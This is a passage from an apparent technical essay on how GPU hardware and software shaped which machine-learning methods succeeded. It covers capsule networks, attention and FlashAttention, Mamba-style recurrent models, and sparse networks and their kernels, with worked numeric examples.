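*Learning with Capsules*, a 2022 survey, describes a convolutional capsule model that needed about a quarter of the arithmetic and a sixteenth of the weights of a comparable convolutional network. It still ran significantly slower in both TensorFlow and PyTorch and ran out of memory at much smaller model sizes. This would be a clear example of the hardware lottery if capsules were otherwise the better method.

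Most accuracy tests suggest that they weren't. In *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) switched off the routing, the slowest part of the network, in five kinds of capsule network, giving every connection the same fixed strength. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, the original design scored 90.9% without routing, 88.4% with three rounds of it and 86.5% with ten. Only one of the five designs did better with routing, by 0.15 percentage points, which is well within the variation between runs.

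Results in the 2017 paper hint at this. One round amounts to no routing, because the coefficients keep their equal starting values. On MNIST, Sabour and colleagues report an error rate of 0.29% with one round and 0.25% with three, a difference of four errors per 10,000 images. Routing helped much more with overlapping digits, where it cut the error rate from 7.5% to 5.2%.

Capsules also fail to scale for a reason unrelated to chips. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) trained 121 versions of the original design and found that many capsules "died", meaning their activity stayed close to zero for every image. In a network with five capsule layers, 63% of the capsules in the fourth layer were dead. The cause is the training procedure, which changes a capsule's weights in proportion to its activity. The signal that could revive the capsule passes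 through those same weights, so once the weights and activity are both near zero, neither can recover. *Vanishing Activations*, another 2023 paper, tested three later designs with up to ten capsule layers and also found that deeper networks had more dead capsules and that accuracy fell as capsules died.

Routing also requires a lot of computation in theory. Mitterreiter and colleagues compare it with attention, the central operation in the transformer. For *n* vectors of *d* numbers each, the number of operations grows as *n*²*d*² in routing and as *n*²*d* + *nd*² in attention. With 1,000 vectors of 16 numbers, routing takes about 256 million operations and attention about 16 million, ignoring constant factors. Attention also avoids dead units, because each receiver divides its weighting among the senders and so always gets a full share of input. In routing, each sender divides its output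 among the receivers, which can leave a receiver with almost nothing.

The best evidence for capsules comes from a version designed to suit existing software. *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* (Zhao and Cheng, 2021) computed the votes with ordinary convolutions, which frameworks run fast, and replaced the repeated rounds of routing with a single pass. This network depended on routing, and its error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.9% to 33.0% when the connection strengths were fixed. Capsules were invented to recognize objects from new viewpoints, and the network also did this well. On photographs of toys taken from new directions, it scored 86.9%, while a convolutional network with 17 times as many weights scored 80.0%.

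On ImageNet, however, Zhao and Cheng's network reached 63.9% accuracy. That beat the previous best capsule result of 60.1%, but AlexNet had reached 62.5% nine years earlier, on a slightly different set of test images, and by 2021 the best convolutional networks were at about 90%. Removing much of the speed penalty had not made capsules competitive on large problems. The other speedups did not revive them either, and in 2025 the blog post *Are Capsule Networks Still Relevant or Headed for the Trash?* discussed why they had never reached mainstream use. Special hardware might not have changed much. Zhang and colleagues designed a memory system with built-in processors for routing, and estimated that it would run capsule networks 2.4 times as fast as a GPU. Even if routing took no time, the average network would be only about four times as fast.

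Slow experiments may have discouraged the work that would have fixed these faults. Ordinary deep networks once had a similar problem with shrinking error signals, and researchers solved it after GPUs made experiments quick. Memory limits also hindered capsule research. Paik and colleagues had to cut their batch size from 128 images to 32 when they stacked several capsule layers. This argument has some merit for capsules in general, which could be designed in many ways, but it is less convincing for the 2017 design, whose faults appear in networks small enough to train by the dozen. Poor hardware fit and missing kernels slowed capsules down, but the 2017 design probably lost mainly because it worked less well than other networks.

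### Compilers since 2019

Barham and Isard's complaint about software doesn't depend on whether capsules were a good idea, since the next unusual method might be better. Three years later, *Composable and Modular Code Generation in MLIR* (2022), a paper on building compilers, still described machine learning systems as "stuck in a rut".

The tools that most PyTorch users now have address several of the problems that slowed Nair and Jiang. In Triton, a programmer describes the operation on a whole block of numbers, and the compiler divides the block among threads and schedules when data moves onto the chip. `torch.compile`, which generates Triton code, can fuse small steps such as squashing. It also generates kernels for the backward pass, so researchers no longer have to write out the derivative by hand.

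Researchers are also working on the problem of data order. Axe, a system by Hou, Jin and colleagues (2026), uses named axes to describe where each number is stored, both within a chip and across many chips. These axes are much like the named dimensions that Barham and Isard wanted. Hou, Jin and colleagues report performance close to that of hand-tuned kernels on recent GPUs. Axe still lets the programmer control individual threads, which suggests its main users will be people who write kernels for a living.

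These compilers help most when the problem is a missing kernel. They can cut the hundredfold excess in memory traffic caused by building capsules from unsuitable kernels. But they can't change the order of the calculation, and each round of routing by agreement has to wait for the votes of all 1,152 capsules before the next can begin.

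## Transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models

Recurrent neural networks, which most language researchers used until about 2017, process text one word at a time and must finish each word before starting the next. The transformer processes all the words of a training text at once. It replaced recurrent networks and now underlies nearly all language models. Researchers have since revived recurrence in forms redesigned to suit GPUs.

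### One token at a time, or all at once

A recurrent network reads a text from left to right and keeps a running summary of it, called the hidden state, which is a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. At each token it computes a new state from the old one:

*h*ₜ = tanh(*W* · *h*ₜ₋₁ + *U* · *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the vector for token *t*, *W* and *U* are learned matrices, and tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. A GPU can compute all the products *U* · *x*ₜ together, since none depends on another. But it has to compute the states in order, because each depends on the one before it. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, and extra processors don't help. A text of 4,096 tokens takes 4,096 steps, each too small to use a large chip's full capacity.

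*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, says that the sequential nature of recurrence "precludes parallelization within training examples". Researchers can instead fill the chip by training a recurrent network on many texts at once, but long texts leave little memory for this.

Their replacement relies on attention alone. For each token the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are three vectors. The dot product of one token's query with another's key scores how relevant the second token is to the first. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. With the vectors for all tokens stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, and *d* as the length of a key, the whole calculation is

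attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ ÷ √*d*) · *V*

A transformer's attention step amounts to two large matrix multiplications with a softmax in between. The full text is already available during training, so the network can predict every next token in a single pass, while a mask hides later tokens from earlier ones. It has to go one token at a time only when it generates new text.

Hardware influenced the transformer's attention formula, which computes each score with a dot product. An older version of attention used a small neural network instead. Vaswani and colleagues considered the two similar in theoretical complexity, but the dot product was much faster in practice because it could use "highly optimized matrix multiplication code".

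The drawback is that the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. For *n* tokens and vectors of *d* numbers, an attention layer needs about *n*²*d* operations and a recurrent layer about *nd*². With *d* at 512, as in the smaller of the two original transformers, and constant factors ignored, the costs are:

| Tokens in the text | Attention | Recurrence | Recurrent steps in sequence |
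|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 million | 13 million | 50 |
| 4,096 | 8.6 billion | 1.1 billion | 4,096 |
| 100,000 | 5.1 trillion | 26 billion | 100,000 |

Translation systems in 2017 handled one sentence at a time, and on inputs that short, attention needed less arithmetic than recurrence as well as fewer steps. On English-to-German translation, the smaller transformer scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after training for 12 hours on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. Google's earlier recurrent system scored 24.6 and took about seven times as much computation to train. The larger transformer, trained with about as much computation as the recurrent system, scored 28.4.

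The estimates of computation actually measure GPU time. The small transformer's figure, 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, is what eight P100s would do in 12 hours at close to full speed. If a recurrent network leaves its chips idle, that time still counts as computation. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the transformer's apparent win at equal computation comes from a better method and how much from a better fit to the chip.

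Attention has one advantage on any hardware. In a recurrent network, information from the first word of a text must persist through 99 updates of the hidden state to affect how the network processes the hundredth word. Attention connects the two words directly, which should make relationships between distant words easier to learn.

### The same attention with less memory traffic

Even attention did not fit the GPU perfectly at first, because standard implementations wrote the table of attention scores to the GPU's main memory and then read it back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a fused kernel of the same name that avoids this traffic.

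The softmax is hard to compute in blocks because each result depends on the whole row. It divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the row's exponentials, and programs first subtract the row's largest score to keep the numbers manageable. FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and sum, and corrects them as it processes each block.

Suppose a row has the scores 2, 4, 5 and 1, in two blocks of two. After the first block, the maximum is 4 and the sum is *e*⁻² + *e*⁰ = 1.135. The second block raises the maximum to 5, so the kernel multiplies the old sum by *e*⁴⁻⁵, which gives 0.418, and adds *e*⁰ + *e*⁻⁴ = 1.018. The total, 1.436, is what it would have got from all four scores at once. It corrects the partly finished output in the same way. For the backward pass, the kernel recomputes the scores instead of storing them, which takes extra arithmetic but saves more time than it costs.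 On an Nvidia A100, with a medium-sized version of the language model GPT-2, Dao and colleagues measured:

| Attention, forward and backward | Standard | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

Training the small version of GPT-2 on eight A100s took 2.7 days, compared with 4.7 days using Nvidia's Megatron library and 9.5 days using the popular Hugging Face code. All three models predicted text equally well. The time saved could also be used to train on longer texts. With four times the context, training took 3.6 days, still less than Megatron took with the shorter context, and the model's predictions improved.

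FlashAttention also made approximating attention less useful. Researchers had proposed many methods that avoid computing all *n*² scores, but many of these reduced arithmetic without saving time, and few people adopted them. On a benchmark with sequences of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, FlashAttention made an ordinary transformer 2.4 times as fast, while six approximations gave speedups of 1.3 to 2.5 times. Only Linformer was faster than FlashAttention, and its average accuracy was 54.9%, against FlashAttention's 59.8%. The approximations ran in their reference implementations, so part of the difference in speed may come from FlashAttention's better engineering. The approximations are still faster on long texts, because the work of computing exact attention grows with the square of the length.

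The first FlashAttention was a CUDA kernel, and its successors have become more closely tied to particular Nvidia chips. FlashAttention-3 targets the H100. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) rewrote the method for the B200 in *FlashAttention-4*. The B200's tensor cores are twice as fast as the H100's, but the chip computes no more exponentials per clock cycle. Each of its multiprocessors can do 8,192 matrix operations per cycle but only 16 exponentials. For a typical block of 128 × 128 scores, the multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles. The new kernel therefore approximates some exponentials with polynomials on the ordinary arithmetic units. It runs up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library and reaches 71% of the chip's peak speed.

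Some of the H100's tensor-core instructions don't exist on the B200, so even Nvidia's customers can't always carry a fast kernel from one generation to the next. Specialists rewrite the transformer's kernels for each new generation. Zadouri and colleagues, who wrote FlashAttention-4, include people from Nvidia, Meta and two universities. By September 2026, Stashuk, Yu and Shah had outperformed FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3% on the B200, using an extended version of Triton (*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, 2026).

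Nvidia's chips have also become better suited to attention. The B300 computes 32 exponentials per cycle on each multiprocessor, twice as many as the B200, according to *FLAMIA* (2026), which presents another set of attention kernels. Whatever Nvidia's reasons, the change eases a bottleneck in one of the most widely used operations in AI, which is the kind of feedback Hooker predicted.

### Variants of attention

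In 2022, each variant of attention still needed its own CUDA kernel, and Dao and colleagues called for a tool that would make variants easier to write. PyTorch's FlexAttention is such a tool, and its developers present it as an answer to the "software lottery". It lets researchers change the table of scores that attention computes. Recurrent networks have no such table, so FlexAttention makes it easier to test variations on the transformer but not the transformer's rivals.

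Some variants save time by skipping most of the scores, and their designs also had to suit the chip. Dao and colleagues built a version of FlashAttention that skips whole blocks of the table rather than scattered single entries, because the kernel loads and multiplies entire blocks anyway. It ran two to four times as fast as FlashAttention, and its average accuracy on their benchmark, 59.6%, was almost the same.

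In that version, the pattern of skipped blocks was fixed in advance. In Native Sparse Attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2025 and described as "hardware-aligned", the model selects which blocks of text to read. Each block consists of neighboring tokens, so that the GPU can load it in one piece and pass it to the tensor cores. Without hardware constraints, a design might select individual tokens instead.

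### Computing a recurrence in parallel

Recurrent networks became competitive again once researchers removed the squashing function between steps. What remains is a linear recurrence:

*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ · *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ

The number *a*ₜ sets how much of the old state to keep, and *b*ₜ is what the new token adds. Applying (*a*₁, *b*₁) and then (*a*₂, *b*₂) to a state *h* gives *a*₂(*a*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂, which is a single step of the same form, (*a*₂*a*₁, *a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂). The combination is associative, meaning that the grouping doesn't affect the result, so a chip can combine steps before the state they will apply to is available. No such short formula exists with a tanh between the steps.

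Take a starting state of 8 and four steps:

| Step | *a* | *b* | State, computed one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 × 8 + 2 = 6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 6 + 1 = 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 × 4 + 3 = 5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.2 × 5 + 6 = 7 |

A parallel program needs two rounds instead of four:

1. It combines steps 1 and 2 into (0.25, 2) and, at the same time, steps 3 and 4 into (0.1, 6.6).
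2. It combines those two results into (0.025, 6.8), which covers all four steps. At the same time, it combines (0.25, 2) with step 3 to get (0.125, 4), which covers the first three.

Every state can now be calculated directly from the starting value. The fourth is 0.025 × 8 + 6.8 = 7, and the third is 0.125 × 8 + 4 = 5. This procedure is called a parallel scan. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so 4,096 steps take about 12 rounds in the simplest version. *SSM-RDU* (2025) notes that this version does more work in total because it performs roughly *N* log₂ *N* combinations for *N* steps.

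In a real network the state is a vector, and if *a*ₜ were a full matrix, combining two steps would mean multiplying two matrices. To avoid this, designers usually make a second concession and let each number in the state decay separately, without mixing it with the others during the update.

### Mamba's kernel

State-space models are linear recurrences whose equations come from control engineering. The early ones used the same *a* for every token and the same rule for turning a token into *b*, so the whole recurrence could be computed as one long convolution, which GPUs handle well. But because these models treated every token the same way, they couldn't selectively remember a name and ignore an "um".

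*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) made the rules depend on the token. Earlier researchers had tried special cases of this idea, but they kept to fixed rules because they could compute only those efficiently. In a test that required copying certain tokens and skipping the rest, a model with fixed rules got 18.3% right, while the same model with token-dependent rules got 97.0%. This is strong evidence that a good idea had been held back because it was hard to compute efficiently.

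Mamba expands each number in its input into a state of 16 numbers, and an ordinary program would be slow because it would write all of those states to main memory for every token. Gu and Dao wrote a fused kernel that loads the small inputs, expands them on the chip, runs the parallel scan there and writes back only the outputs. Like FlashAttention, it recomputes intermediate values for the backward pass instead of storing them. The kernel was 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard scan in PyTorch and faster than FlashAttention-2 on texts longer than about 2,000 tokens.

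Much of Mamba's kernel code is specific to Nvidia. According to *2DMamba* (2024), it uses Nvidia's CUB library for the scan. It also runs threads in the GPU's lockstep groups of 32, so even a short sequence takes up at least 32 threads. *SF-Mamba* (2026), which applies the method to images, attributes this limit to GPU hardware rather than to the scan. The mathematics doesn't require an Nvidia chip, but anyone moving Mamba to other hardware has to replace the kernel before the model is worth running.

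### Mamba-2 and the tensor cores

Mamba's scan was fast but left the tensor cores idle. An H100's tensor cores handle 16-bit numbers about 15 times as fast as its ordinary cores handle 32-bit ones, according to *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III*, a blog post on Mamba's successor. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) rewrote the recurrence as a matrix multiplication to use the faster units.

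The four-step example shows how this is possible. The last state is a weighted sum of everything that went in:

*h*₄ = 0.025 × 8 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 1 × 6 = 7

Each input's weight is the product of the *a* values that come after it. The other states are also weighted sums of the inputs, so the weights for all the states form a triangular matrix, and multiplying it by the inputs gives every state at once. The full calculation is much like attention without the softmax, with scores that shrink as tokens get further apart.

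Multiplying by the whole matrix would bring back the cost that grows with the square of the length. Dao and Gu avoid this by cutting the text into chunks. With 4,096 tokens and chunks of 64, the program

1. computes each chunk's outputs as if the text began there, by matrix multiplication,
2. computes the state that each chunk would pass on, also by matrix multiplication,
3. runs a scan over the 64 chunk states to find the true state at each boundary, and
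4. adds the effect of that true state to each chunk's outputs, again by matrix multiplication.

Only the third step is a scan, and it covers 64 items instead of 4,096. The new method ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's kernel and allowed a state at least eight times as large. It matched FlashAttention-2's speed at about 2,000 tokens and was six times as fast at 16,000. A basic version takes about 25 lines of code.

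As a third concession, Mamba-2 makes a whole group of numbers in the state share one decay rate, so one triangular matrix serves them all. In Mamba, each number can decay at its own rate, which would require a separate matrix for each. Dao and Gu say the change slightly reduces expressive power in return for much faster training.

Mamba-2's designers also changed the model to suit software written for transformers, which they call a major obstacle to adopting new designs. When engineers split a layer across several GPUs, the chips have to stop and add up their partial results. According to GoombaLab's *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part IV*, Mamba needed two such stops per layer, while Mamba-2 needs one, the same as a transformer block.

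Two years later, *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes both of Mamba's inventors, reported that the concessions had made Mamba-2 worse than the original when both models have the same budget for generating text. Mamba-2 also fails at some very simple tasks, such as telling whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A natural way to keep track is to flip the sign of the state each time a one appears, but Mamba-2 multiplies its state only by numbers between 0 and 1, which can't flip a sign. Mamba-3 uses complex numbers, which can rotate the state by half a turn and so reverse its sign. It computes the rotation efficiently with the rotary embeddings that transformers already use.

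Mamba-3 was also designed for a change in what companies need from their chips. Mamba-2 was built for fast training, but much of the computation now goes into generating text. There, the recurrence does little arithmetic for each byte it moves, which leaves the chip waiting for memory. One version of Mamba-3 uses that time to update its state with a small matrix multiplication, doing up to four times as much arithmetic in about the same time.

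### Recurrent and hybrid models in 2026

When a transformer generates text, it keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A recurrent model's state stays the same size. Gu and Dao found that Mamba generated text four to five times as fast as a transformer of similar size, mainly because it needed less memory for each text and could process more texts at once. But a fixed-size state can't hold every detail of a long document, while attention can look up any of them.

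Hybrid models use recurrent layers alongside some attention layers. Lahoti and colleagues cite large hybrids from Nvidia, Tencent and Moonshot AI, and report that these match pure transformers while being much more efficient. Large commercial models therefore now use recurrence, though in combination with attention. In the same month as that paper, Zadouri and colleagues still described the transformer as the main architecture behind nearly all AI applications. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish full designs for their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell how much recurrence those contain.

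Purely recurrent models have compared well with transformers, but only in small tests. In tests with up to 1.3 billion weights and matched training, Mamba equaled a strong transformer recipe. Dao and Gu report that Mamba-2 predicted text better than both for the same training time. At 1.5 billion weights, the best version of Mamba-3 scored 2.2 percentage points higher than a transformer on a set of language tasks and 1.9 points higher than Mamba-2. The models' inventors ran all of these tests, at sizes far below those of leading systems. The results show that recurrent models can compete with transformers at small scale, which no one has shown for capsules, but not whether they still would with a thousand times the computation.

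### Rejected or reshaped

Hardware kept some of these ideas out of use for a time. Researchers avoided token-dependent state-space models until Mamba's kernel made them practical, and they largely gave up the classical recurrent network, whose steps must run one after another even on a parallel chip. More often, they changed an idea to suit the hardware. They removed the squashing function from recurrence, then the mixing of numbers within the state, then the separate decay rates. The essay in Computer Architecture Today calls this habit of turning every problem into matrix multiplication "MatMul-reduction". Each change made the model faster but removed some of its abilities, and Mamba-3 suggests that researchers can recover some of them.

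Yazdanbakhsh worries that chips designed around transformers could sideline other approaches, such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once. Text diffusion may be a poor example, since its models usually contain transformers and so benefit from the same chips. A method whose steps can't be combined or regrouped is at greater risk.

Most of the pressure came from the design of parallel chips in general. Google's TPUs also reward large matrix multiplications, so recurrent networks would probably have developed in the same direction without CUDA. Nvidia's software had more effect on who could show that a new idea worked. Tri Dao, who co-invented Mamba, was also the lead author of FlashAttention, and few researchers with an unusual design can write a kernel of that quality. Gu and Dao's comparison lacks complete results on long texts for two rival recurrent designs, RWKV and RetNet,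 because without efficient implementations they ran out of memory or would have taken too long to train.

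## Sparse networks: zeros that GPUs cannot skip

Researchers brought recurrence back by rewriting it as matrix multiplication, but sparse networks are harder to adapt because their appeal is that they leave out most of the multiplications. To *prune* a trained network, a program sets its least important weights to zero, usually the smallest ones, and trains the rest a little longer. Networks tolerate this well. In *One Loop, Two Gains*, Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2026) removed up to 95% of the weights from image classifiers without losing accuracy. Multiplying by zero contributes nothing, so in principle a network pruned that much needs about a twentieth of the arithmetic. But on a GPU it may run no faster than the original, and sometimes it runs slower.

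### Why scattered zeros save no time

Pruning leaves zeros in no regular pattern, which makes them hard for a GPU to skip. This is known as unstructured sparsity. In the 8 × 8 matrix below, 58 of the 64 entries (91%) are zero. The lines divide it into 4 × 4 blocks, the kind a tensor core multiplies.

```
0 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 0
0 7 0 0 | 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 2
0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0
--------+--------
5 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0
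0 0 0 0 | 0 0 4 0
0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0
```

Multiplying this matrix by a list of eight numbers takes only six multiplications that matter. But every block contains at least one nonzero number, so a chip that works in blocks has to load all four blocks and do all 64 multiplications. If the six nonzero numbers were all in the top left block, the chip could skip the other three blocks and do only 16 multiplications.

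If 90% of a matrix's entries are zero and the zeros fall at random, the probability that a 4 × 4 block is empty is 0.9¹⁶, or 19%. Real kernels use much larger blocks, which are even less likely to be empty. For a 16 × 16 block, the probability is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about two in a trillion.

A program can instead store only the nonzero numbers, along with their positions, and multiply them one by one on the GPU's ordinary cores. This skips the zeros but doesn't use the tensor cores, which are about 15 times as fast on an H100. If a tenth of the numbers are nonzero, the program does a tenth of the arithmetic at a fifteenth of the speed, so it takes about 1.5 times as long as multiplying everything on the tensor cores.

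By that count, the ordinary cores should be more efficient once about 93% of the entries are zero. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that in tests at OpenAI, they were more efficient only when more than 99% of the weights were zero. Scattered weights also need inputs from scattered places in memory, which rules out tiling.

Grouping the remaining weights into blocks helps if someone writes a fast kernel for them. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tested one layer of a small Llama language model with 5% of its weights left. When those weights were scattered, PyTorch's sparse format was far slower than dense multiplication. PyTorch's block kernels were also slower than dense multiplication, but custom kernels ran 1.49 times as fast as dense with 16 × 16 blocks and 2.33 times as fast with 64 × 64 blocks.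 This suggests that blocks were held back mostly by a lack of good software, whereas scattered weights were a poor fit for the chip itself.

### Two zeros in every four

Nvidia's answer is 2:4 sparsity, which requires at least two zeros in every group of four neighboring numbers. Its GPUs have supported this since the A100 generation of 2020. Suppose a group of weights is 0.9, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The program drops the two smallest, stores 0.9 and 0.7, and gives each a two-bit label for its position, first and fourth. The tensor core uses the labels to pick the first and fourth numbers from the matching group in the other matrix, so it does two multiplications instead of four. Every group takes the same amount of work, which keeps the calculation regular.

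In theory this doubles the speed of a multiplication. On Nvidia's B200, *SlideSparse* (2026) measured a speedup of about 1.6 times for 16-bit matrices with 4,096 or more rows. Sparse matrices with 1,024 rows or fewer ran 10% to 16% slower than dense ones. The speedup also cannot exceed two times, however many zeros the matrix has. The 8 × 8 matrix above already obeys the 2:4 rule, but the chip would still process two numbers in every group of four, most of them zeros.

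In 2020, Hooker expected new chips or specialized kernels to soon fix the poor support for scattered zeros. Nvidia has supported 2:4 sparsity in every chip generation since, but it only works for zeros in a regular pattern. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, reports that vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source programs for running and compressing language models, removed their 2:4 support in 2026 because few people used it.

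Qin's experiments suggest why. Storing a model's numbers less precisely can also make it faster, and going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed in theory, just as 2:4 does. Rounding keeps an approximation of every number, while 2:4 deletes half of them, and storing the rest more precisely can't recover what was deleted. On random numbers from a bell curve, 2:4 causes an error of 36% even with the surviving numbers stored at 16 bits, while rounding all of them to 8 bits causes an error of 0.6%. The 2:4 version also takes more memory, at 9 bits per original number including position labels. In tests on two language models with 8 billion weights each, lower precision was more accurate than 2:4 at every memory budget. For every theoretical speed of 2:4, some dense format was both faster and more accurate.

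The exception is when a chip supports no lower precision. On an H100, adding 2:4 to an 8-bit model let it read prompts 27% faster, and it solved grade-school math problems about as well as the dense model. But this model had been retrained on 13 billion tokens. Without retraining, accuracy on those problems fell from 55% to 3%. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also require a different pattern for 4-bit numbers, which keeps or drops them in pairs, so a model retrained for 2:4 doesn't fit it. After a billion tokens of retraining for the new pattern, Qin's model solved 13% of the problems, against 46% for the dense 4-bit version.

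This idea got both the hardware and the software it needed, and mostly lost to a better alternative. That looks more like a loss on merit than a case of the hardware lottery. Nvidia also built fast low-precision units, but the comparison at equal memory doesn't depend on their speed. The result is weaker evidence about unstructured pruning, which can keep whichever weights matter most and doesn't have to drop two from every group.

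### Skipping whole blocks

Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic in a way that suits GPUs much better. A layer is split into smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If it picks, say, four of 64, the chip skips the other 60, which saves 94% of the layer's arithmetic. Each chosen expert is an ordinary dense matrix, which tensor cores are built to handle. Gao and colleagues class these models as dense because almost none of their weights are zero.

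In *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (February 2026), Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues combined this kind of routing with Nvidia's pattern to speed up training at Meta. They worked on the feed-forward layers, which follow attention in a transformer and process each token separately. Training such a layer takes six matrix multiplications, and they made one of the two matrices in each multiplication sparse. Some of these sparse matrices hold weights, which they pruned to 2:4. Others hold activations, the numbers the layer computes for each token. With the function they chose, squared ReLU, over 90% of the activations were zero.

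The 2:4 pattern can exploit only half of those zeros, so for activations they used a stricter one. In one version, the program takes blocks of 64 rows and 16 columns, keeps four columns in each, and applies 2:4 to those four. This leaves two of every 16 numbers in each row, and the multiplication runs about six times as fast. Real activations don't follow this pattern, so a router assigns each token to a group of neurons and sorts the tokens by group.

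Madhyastha and colleagues summarize the training speedup as 1.4 to 1.7 times, but their detailed results give 1.35 times for a model with 1 billion weights and 1.39 times for one with 7 billion. They estimated these figures from timings of single multiplications, not a full training run. Sparse training alone made the models slightly worse, so they finished with ordinary dense training, which brought average test scores back level with dense models. The smaller model had 30,000 sparse steps and 30,000 dense ones. They estimate that a sparse step is 2.2 times as fast as a dense one, which would make the whole run about 1.37 times as fast, close to their detailed result.

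The figure for the larger model is harder to explain. That model was trained for 10,000 sparse steps and 38,000 dense ones. If the dense model it was compared with also took 48,000 steps, training would be only 1.26 times as fast even if the sparse steps took no time at all. If the sparse steps ran 2.2 times as fast as dense ones, training would be about 1.13 times as fast.

### New kernels for irregular zeros

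A month later, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) addressed zeros that follow no pattern. The team, from Nvidia and the Japanese company Sakana AI, also exploited zeros in the activations and left the weights dense. They used ReLU in the feed-forward layers and added a small penalty during training to discourage large activations. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, each of these layers has 5,632 neurons, and with the recommended penalty fewer than 30 of them were active for an average token.

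Zeros in activations are easier to exploit than zeros in weights. A gated feedforward layer has three weight matrices, and the first, the gate, determines which neurons are active. For each inactive neuron, the program can skip an entire column of the second matrix and an entire row of the third. The weights it still needs are in full columns and rows, rather than scattered like the nonzero weights in a pruned matrix.

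The difficulty is finding the active neurons without wasting the time saved. An older format, ELLPACK, pushes the nonzero numbers in each row to the left and records which columns they came from. This requires looking at the whole row, but a GPU computes a row in separate tiles, on different groups of threads that can't easily coordinate. The new format, TwELL (short for tile-wise ELLPACK), packs each tile on its own. The work then goes as follows:

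1. A kernel multiplies the inputs by the gate matrix on the tensor cores, as usual.
2. Before writing a tile of results to memory, the same kernel packs the tile's nonzero numbers together and counts them.
3. A second kernel goes through the packed list for each token. For each active neuron, it loads one column and one row of weights and adds that neuron's contribution to the output.

Training needs a further format, because a few tokens activate hundreds of neurons, and giving every token that much space would waste memory. The program stores most tokens compactly and sends the exceptions to ordinary dense multiplication. On H100 GPUs, Cetin and colleagues measured:

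| Weights in the model | Average test accuracy, dense and sparse | Change in speed when running | Change in speed when training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4%, 40.4% | +17.0% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6%, 44.7% | +18.1% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4%, 46.2% | +18.8% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1%, 48.8% | +20.5% | +21.9% |

The benefit grows with size, though the last training figure also reflects a larger batch, which the memory savings made possible. The gains are still small compared with the number of zeros, because the kernels skip more than 99% of the work in only two of the layer's three multiplications. The gate multiplication remains dense, and attention takes as long as before.

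This is the specialized kernel that Hooker expected, but it came six years later and works only for activations. Writing it also took unusual expertise. Three of the six authors work at Nvidia, and they wrote the code in CUDA for one generation of its chips. Researchers elsewhere had known about these zeros for years, but official sparse kernels often ran slower than dense ones, so they had little reason to train models with more zeros.

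### Networks sparse enough to read

Besides speed, researchers want zeros because they may make networks easier to understand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned, partly to find dangerous behavior that ordinary tests might miss. This is difficult in dense networks because each neuron connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated computations. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. Their sparsest models kept about 1 weight in 1,000.

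They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and connections, that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value. Circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later attention step copies the type from the opening mark.

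Gao and colleagues also predicted a mistake by reading a circuit. One model tracked how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues call these sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. GPUs can skip little of the work, because even if only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and those weights are placed at random, fewer than 2% of 64 × 64 blocks are empty. The team tried 2:4 sparsity, but it generally gave less than the theoretical doubling in speed. They also found faster methods for individual operations, such as selecting the largest weights.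 Part of the inefficiency still comes from missing software, because using sparse kernels throughout training would have meant rebuilding their code in a way that slowed down experiments.

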